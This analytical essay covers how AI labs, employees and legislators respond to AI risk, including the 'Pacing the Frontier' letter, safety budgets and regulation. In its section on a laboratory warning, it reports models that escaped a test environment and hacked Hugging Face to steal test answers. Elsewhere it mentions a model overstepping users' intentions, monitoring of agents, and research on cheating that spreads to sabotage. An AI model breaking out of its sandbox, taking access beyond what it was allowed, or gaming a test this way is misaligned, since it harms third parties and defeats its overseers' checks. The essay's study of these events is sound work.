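In 2023 OpenAI set up a "superalignment" team to work out how to control AI much more intelligent than people. Its leaders were Ilya Sutskever, the company's chief scientist, and Jan Leike, who had run the RLHF team. OpenAI promised the team 20 per cent of the computing power the company had secured, but *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) notes that it reportedly broke this promise. Five people who knew the team's work told Fortune (2024) that the team had struggled to get computing power. Both leaders left in May 2024, and Leike wrote that safety had "taken a backseat to shiny products". *OpenAI's long-term safety team disbands* (Axios, 2024) reported that the company was moving the team's work into its other research groups.

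Leike's earlier team had produced InstructGPT, probably the most commercially useful alignment work to that point. Two years later, he could not get the resources for research that had no foreseeable product. His case counts against the hope that useful safety work gives researchers lasting influence, because a company may fund only the safety work that helps sell its products.

The staff who left continued their work elsewhere. Fortune (2024) listed eight more people who left that summer, including co-founder John Schulman and researchers Jan Hendrik Kirchner and Todor Markov. By 2026 Leike, Kirchner and Markov were at Anthropic, and Schulman was chief scientist of Thinking Machines, another AI company. Their moves therefore strengthened the safety teams of OpenAI's rivals, and probably their products.

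Companies have since shown some restraint. In November 2026 Anthropic disclosed that it had delayed pretraining its next model, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026) reports that the company mainly wanted time to protect the model from theft and improve its alignment, and that no security incident had prompted the decision. This fits the claim that a safety-minded culture produces restraint by itself. OpenAI had paused training in July, but only after two of its models broke out of a test environment and hacked another company, which fits the claim that restraint follows accidents.

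Some staff want much more than a six-week delay. *Top AI builders are telling us plainly* (VandeHei and Allen, 2026) cites reporting that many employees of both companies think it is no longer safe to release their strongest internal models, and that some want to stop training new ones.

Employees have also tried to limit how customers use today's models. TechRadar's *Hundreds of Google and OpenAI employees sign open letter* reported that Anthropic had refused to let the US military use its models for domestic mass surveillance or for weapons that act without human control, and that the Pentagon had responded by labelling the company a "supply chain risk". Nearly a thousand Google and OpenAI employees urged their companies to resist the same pressure. Both companies were reportedly negotiating to take up the arrangement that Anthropic had rejected, and one company's refusal does little to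 restrain a customer who can go to its competitors.

### Who signed "Pacing the Frontier"

On 28 July 2026 more than 1,100 employees of AI companies published a statement called "Pacing the Frontier". They asked the US government to support an international effort to build the tools "needed to deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". They did not yet ask anyone to slow down. The non-profits Guidelight AI Standards and Encode AI helped organise the statement, according to The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research*.

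thezvi, in *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*, quotes a tally from that evening which uses LinkedIn to estimate the size of each company.

| Company | Signatures | Share of staff |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 546 | 9.8% |
| OpenAI | 350 | 3.3% |
| Google DeepMind | 199 | 1.9% |

The DeepMind share is probably too high, because some of those signatories work elsewhere in Google. Anthropic's staff were about three times as likely to sign as OpenAI's. The work of Anthropic's staff may have made them more worried, but the company also attracts people who were already worried. Its chief executive signed too, which made signing safer for other employees.

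*Pacing the Frontier* (akrolsmir, 2026) includes a copy of the list with job titles and all 70 public comments, which give a little more evidence. Only about ten of the 70 commenters have a title that mentions safety, security, oversight or evaluation, though some with the common title "Member of Technical Staff" may also do this work. Some of these commenters connect their stance to their work. Ethan Perez, who leads an alignment team at Anthropic, wrote that safety teams have to sprint every few months to prevent new risks, and will eventually meet problems that need more time. Matthew Rahtz of Google had spent three years evaluating what AI can do and still found the recent pace shocking.

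But people who build the models gave similar reasons. Nicholas Joseph, who leads pretraining at Anthropic, wrote that models do more of the work every month and that a rapid acceleration might be dangerous. David Clyde, who works on pretraining at OpenAI, said that every path he could see without a negotiated slowdown made him afraid. Seeing the technology up close seems to matter at least as much as working on its faults.

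Present-day harms hardly appear in the comments. One commenter, Mathieu Lariviere of Meta, lists discrimination and privacy violations alongside loss of control and biological weapons. The commenter who most clearly works on current harms is Ullas Gargi, a trust and safety engineer at Meta, who hopes for something like the treaty that protected the ozone layer.

Several people who helped develop RLHF signed, including Dario Amodei, Leike and Daniel Ziegler. They took up that work largely for safety reasons, so they were probably worried before they started it. Finding out whether the work also makes people more worried would require surveying employees before and after they joined a safety team and comparing them with colleagues who joined other teams.

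Signing also required little of the signatories. OpenAI and Anthropic both endorsed the statement, and Nate Soares of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute complained that readers could take phrases such as "address emerging risks" to mean today's accidents, while signatories had extinction in mind. The letter is good evidence that many insiders are worried, but weaker evidence that they would accept a delay to their own projects.

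### Cheaper safety or a bigger budget

Redwood Research distinguishes developing better techniques, which reduce how much usefulness a developer must give up for safety, from persuading or forcing the developer to give up more. Technical work on present-day harms mostly improves techniques. Some hope it will also make companies more careful, so that they accept a larger loss of usefulness for the sake of safety.

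Suppose a company can choose from four measures, each of which makes its product 4 per cent less useful (all the numbers here are invented). Stricter monitoring of its internal agents would cut the risk of losing control by 25 per cent. Tests for hidden aims would cut the remaining risk by 20 per cent. Filtering offensive answers and reminding users to take breaks would not affect that risk, but the public likes both. The table shows how much the risk falls.

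| Safety budget | Company that wants to cut the risk | Company that wants to please the public |
|---|---|---|
| 4% of usefulness | 25% | 0% |
| 8% of usefulness | 40% | 0% |
| 4%, with monitoring and tests at half the cost | 40% | 0% |

Halving the cost of safety helps a company that wants to reduce the risk as much as doubling its budget would. Neither change helps with a company that doesn't want to reduce the risk, because it spends the extra money on something else.

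Redwood Research thinks real pressure often produces the second kind of company. Valuable employees who threaten to resign can choose what to demand and check that they get it. Outsiders have less control. Risk assessors concentrate on what they can justify to their audience, and a law has to specify measures in advance, which inspectors must be able to verify and lobbyists may weaken. Redwood Research doubts that a simple legal limit on risk would work, though it would avoid these problems. Redwood expects companies to run something like a 10 or 20 per cent risk of an AI takeover each year, which regulators would find insane, so any company that passes a legal test will probably have relied on an inaccurate assessment.

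Public anger about today's chatbots can therefore increase a company's safety budget without lowering the risk of catastrophe. The people hired with that money may still be useful. Redwood Research thinks a small number of insiders could prevent a good deal of harm with techniques that require few resources. It also favours methods that outsiders can check and that work even if the company is half-hearted about them.

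### Do customers reward safety?

In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), Anthropic's chief executive describes a "Race to the Top", in which one company's good practices push others to match them. He asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices persuaded them to join, and says those companies then almost always become more interested in the practice. He says something similar happens "sometimes" with customers. He admits that the strategy works best for the leading company, and that being ahead accelerates the field.

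He has an obvious interest in this account, but better evidence on customers is scarce. Nuro refused to use unattended agents until it trusted the safeguards, which shows that a business will delay using a tool to avoid damage to its own work. The Pentagon, however, was a customer that punished Anthropic for its restraint. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, observes that Anthropic is winning the race and has had two consecutive profitable quarters, so a reputation for caution has not ruined it. But its customers may simply prefer its programming tools.

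Buyers have good reason to reward a company for preventing harms that they would suffer themselves, such as deleted files. They have much less reason to pay for protection against a catastrophe that would affect everyone, such as losing control of AI, because each buyer's purchase hardly changes the risk. The market may therefore make companies careful about the first kind of harm but not the second.

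### From an accident to a law

One of the quickest responses to a visible harm involved companion chatbots, which people use for friendship or emotional support. In 2024 a Florida mother sued Character.AI over the suicide of her 14-year-old son, who had become attached to one of its chatbots. In August 2025 the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI over his death. That October, California passed a law requiring operators of companion chatbots to have a procedure for dealing with talk of suicide and to regularly remind children that they are talking to a machine. People who suffer harm can sue under the law. Character.AI stopped under-18s from having open-ended conversations with its chatbots before the law took effect.

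Sexualised deepfakes led to laws as well. After teenagers in Texas and elsewhere found that classmates had made fake nude pictures of them, Congress passed the Take It Down Act in 2025. It makes publishing such images a crime and requires platforms to remove them within 48 hours of a request. Around the start of 2026, users of X used Grok to undress women and children in photographs. Indonesia and Malaysia temporarily blocked Grok, the British regulator Ofcom opened an investigation, and X restricted the feature within weeks.

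These rules apply to a product whether its model is weak or strong, but they cover what the product says or shows to the public, not how a company trains the model or what its own researchers do with it. A developer could obey all of them and still lose control of an agent it has not released.

California passed a law on advanced AI systems two weeks before its law on companion chatbots. It requires the largest developers to publish their plans for preventing catastrophes and to report serious safety incidents. This law did not grow out of the chatbot law. It had a different sponsor, Senator Scott Wiener, who had proposed a stricter version in 2024 that the governor vetoed. Both versions arose mostly from worry about future systems.

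Concern about present harms helped less directly. In mid-2025 Congress considered a moratorium on state AI laws, which would have threatened rules of both kinds. The Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove it, after Senator Marsha Blackburn abandoned a compromise that she thought would leave children and artists unprotected. This is the sort of alliance Casper hoped for. But the senators were defending people against harms that companies had not fixed, so the episode is better evidence for campaigning about present harms than for engineering them away.

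### A warning from inside a laboratory

The hacking incident at OpenAI is a more direct test of the critics' claim because it involved some of the strongest existing models. Nolan (2026) reports in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* that GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model found an unknown flaw during a cybersecurity test and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, to steal the test answers. OpenAI later deactivated the unreleased model and restricted researchers' access to it.

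Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) reported that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally". The damage to a real company had an effect that earlier test results had not. OpenAI had released GPT-5.6 even though its own tests had shown the model overstepping users' intentions.

The breach was also a kind of reward hacking, since the models were trying to score well by stealing the answers. If researchers had already trained this habit out of them, there might have been no breach and no pause, which is what critics of such work fear. However, OpenAI had weakened the unreleased model's refusals for the test, so a fix that only made products refuse harmful requests would not necessarily have hidden the danger. Ordinary security work also helped expose the danger, because Hugging Face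 had detected and contained the intrusion days before OpenAI connected it to its own test.

It is harder to say how much the breach contributed to the calls for a slowdown. OpenAI disclosed it a week before "Pacing the Frontier" appeared, but on 4 June Anthropic had called for a coordinated way to pause development. Only one of the 70 comments on the letter mentions the breach. In September the sponsors of frontier AI laws in New York, Illinois and California called reports of agents cheating on tests and hacking companies a "warning shot". *A Joint Statement of State Legislative Sponsors of Frontier AI Safety Laws* (Bores, Gounardes and colleagues, 2026) asked AI companies to agree on a pace that outsiders could verify. The sponsors said they were turning to the companies because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

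On 12 September Amodei published the first part of his call for a slower pace. Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest laboratories endorsed the idea within nine hours. The companies reached a voluntary accord at the White House on 29 September. Eleven weeks after Amodei's essay, VandeHei and Allen found no new laws and no real enforcement.

The federal government had acted faster when officials feared what customers could do with a model. Its export controls had led Anthropic to suspend Fable 5, and OpenAI had to delay the full release of GPT-5.6 after officials found similar capabilities in it. So visible danger does lead to restraint, but the government has so far mainly restricted who may use a model and left companies free to train the next one.

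### Amodei's proposals and the charge of capture

In the second part of his essay, published on 30 November 2026, Amodei proposed a federal law built on five principles: risk assessments, testing and audits, independent evaluators inside the companies, speed limits on AI that improves itself, and control of the overall pace. The government could block a dangerous training run or release. A company would have to wait 60 to 90 days before using a new model to develop the next one.

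The waiting period has the most effect on the speed of research, because safeguards for customers barely affect when a company's own staff get a model. Anthropic says it will try a voluntary 14-day wait. If each model took six months to build and all of that work required the previous model, a 14-day wait would lengthen the cycle by about 8 per cent, and a wait of 60 to 90 days would lengthen it by a third to a half. The real effect would be smaller, because researchers could keep working with the older model during the wait.

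David Sacks, co-chair of President Trump's science and technology council, called the plan "regulatory capture", meaning that a powerful industry shapes regulation to suit itself. He argued that big laboratories could absorb the fixed costs, but that the plan would not work for the many small custom models that businesses use. His point about costs holds if the law covers everyone. Compliance costs of $10 million a year would be 0.1 per cent of revenue for a company with revenue of $10 billion, but 20 per cent for one with $50 million.

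A law can avoid this by exempting small developers. California's law, for example, reserves its heaviest duties for companies with more than $500 million in revenue. But VandeHei and Allen point out that safety advocates also worry about smaller models, especially those that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards.

Karpf distrusts Amodei for a different reason. He does not think the industry should police itself, least of all under the direction of the leading company, though he agrees that commercial competition makes the risks worse and that regulation can change companies' incentives. A common speed limit might protect Anthropic's lead, but it would also stop Anthropic from immediately using its best model to extend that lead. Amodei also wants states to remain free to pass stricter rules. His proposals could therefore both benefit Anthropic and lower the risk.

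Sacks has a simpler reason for doing little. In an interview described in CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe*, he said the reaction to the warnings was "becoming a panic". If officials believe this, careful companies will not easily persuade them to do more, though another accident might.

### Leaving a fault in place as a warning

The critics' argument seems to support the ugly strategy of leaving today's harms alone in the hope that they provoke a reaction. How wrong this would be depends on who does it. A researcher who chooses to study something else has not wronged the users of a faulty chatbot, but a company that knows about a dangerous fault and says nothing has, because users rely on it to fix the fault or warn them. The company would be using people who never agreed to the risk as a means of frightening legislators.

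The strategy is also a poor gamble on most assumptions. Suppose the risk of catastrophe is 10 per cent, and leaving a fault in place has a 5 per cent chance of causing an accident that leads to a law. If the law would prevent a tenth of catastrophes, the strategy lowers the risk by 0.05 percentage points. A fix that carried over to stronger models and prevented just 1 per cent of catastrophes would lower it by 0.1 points, with no victims. The strategy does better only if the fix would prevent fewer than one catastrophe in 200, and even then people would certainly be harmed for only a small chance of a good law.

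Nobody can choose the size of the accident either. It has to be bad enough to alarm people but not so bad that they cannot recover, and it has to draw their attention to the right danger. The deaths of teenagers who used chatbots, for example, led to rules about chatbots. Redwood Research also expects evidence of misalignment to be confusing enough for developers to partly discredit it. If the public learned that safety researchers had deliberately let people be harmed, it would have little reason to trust their next warning.

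Researchers can avoid most of this by fixing a fault and publishing what it did. *Gender Shades* measured errors that already existed in companies' software and embarrassed the companies into improving it. The Anthropic researchers who studied how cheating spreads produced sabotage in a model nobody else was using. Altman's reaction to the breach suggests that such demonstrations are less persuasive than a real accident, but researchers can repeat them as often as necessary without hurting anyone.

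### Does one worry crowd out another?

In *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) tested whether talk of extinction draws attention away from present harms, as many people who work on those harms fear. They ran three online experiments with 10,800 participants, who each saw news headlines that presented AI as a potential catastrophe, described its immediate effects on society, or emphasised its benefits. Headlines about catastrophe made people more worried about catastrophic risks without making them less worried about current harms. Participants remained much more concerned about immediate harms than about catastrophic risks.

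The experiments measured what individuals think after reading headlines. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) points out that institutions could still be distracted, because funding, expertise and regulators' time are limited. For example, a minister may worry about both present-day harms and future risks but have legislative time for only one bill.

Another version of the complaint is that warnings about extinction attract investment by creating hype. *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) suggests instead that ChatGPT probably attracted the investment and the faster development then made people worry. But it accepts that executives who resist regulation while promising to regulate themselves could distract from current harms.

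Critics of present-day safety work rely on the opposite claim about distraction, that attention to current harms leaves less for extreme ones. Hoes and Gilardi's main result does not settle whether this happens. The evidence from legislatures is mixed. California dealt with companion chatbots and advanced AI within two weeks of each other, so neither kept the other off the agenda. Congress passed a law against sexualised deepfakes in 2025, but by December 2026 it had not acted on the AI companies' requests to be slowed down.
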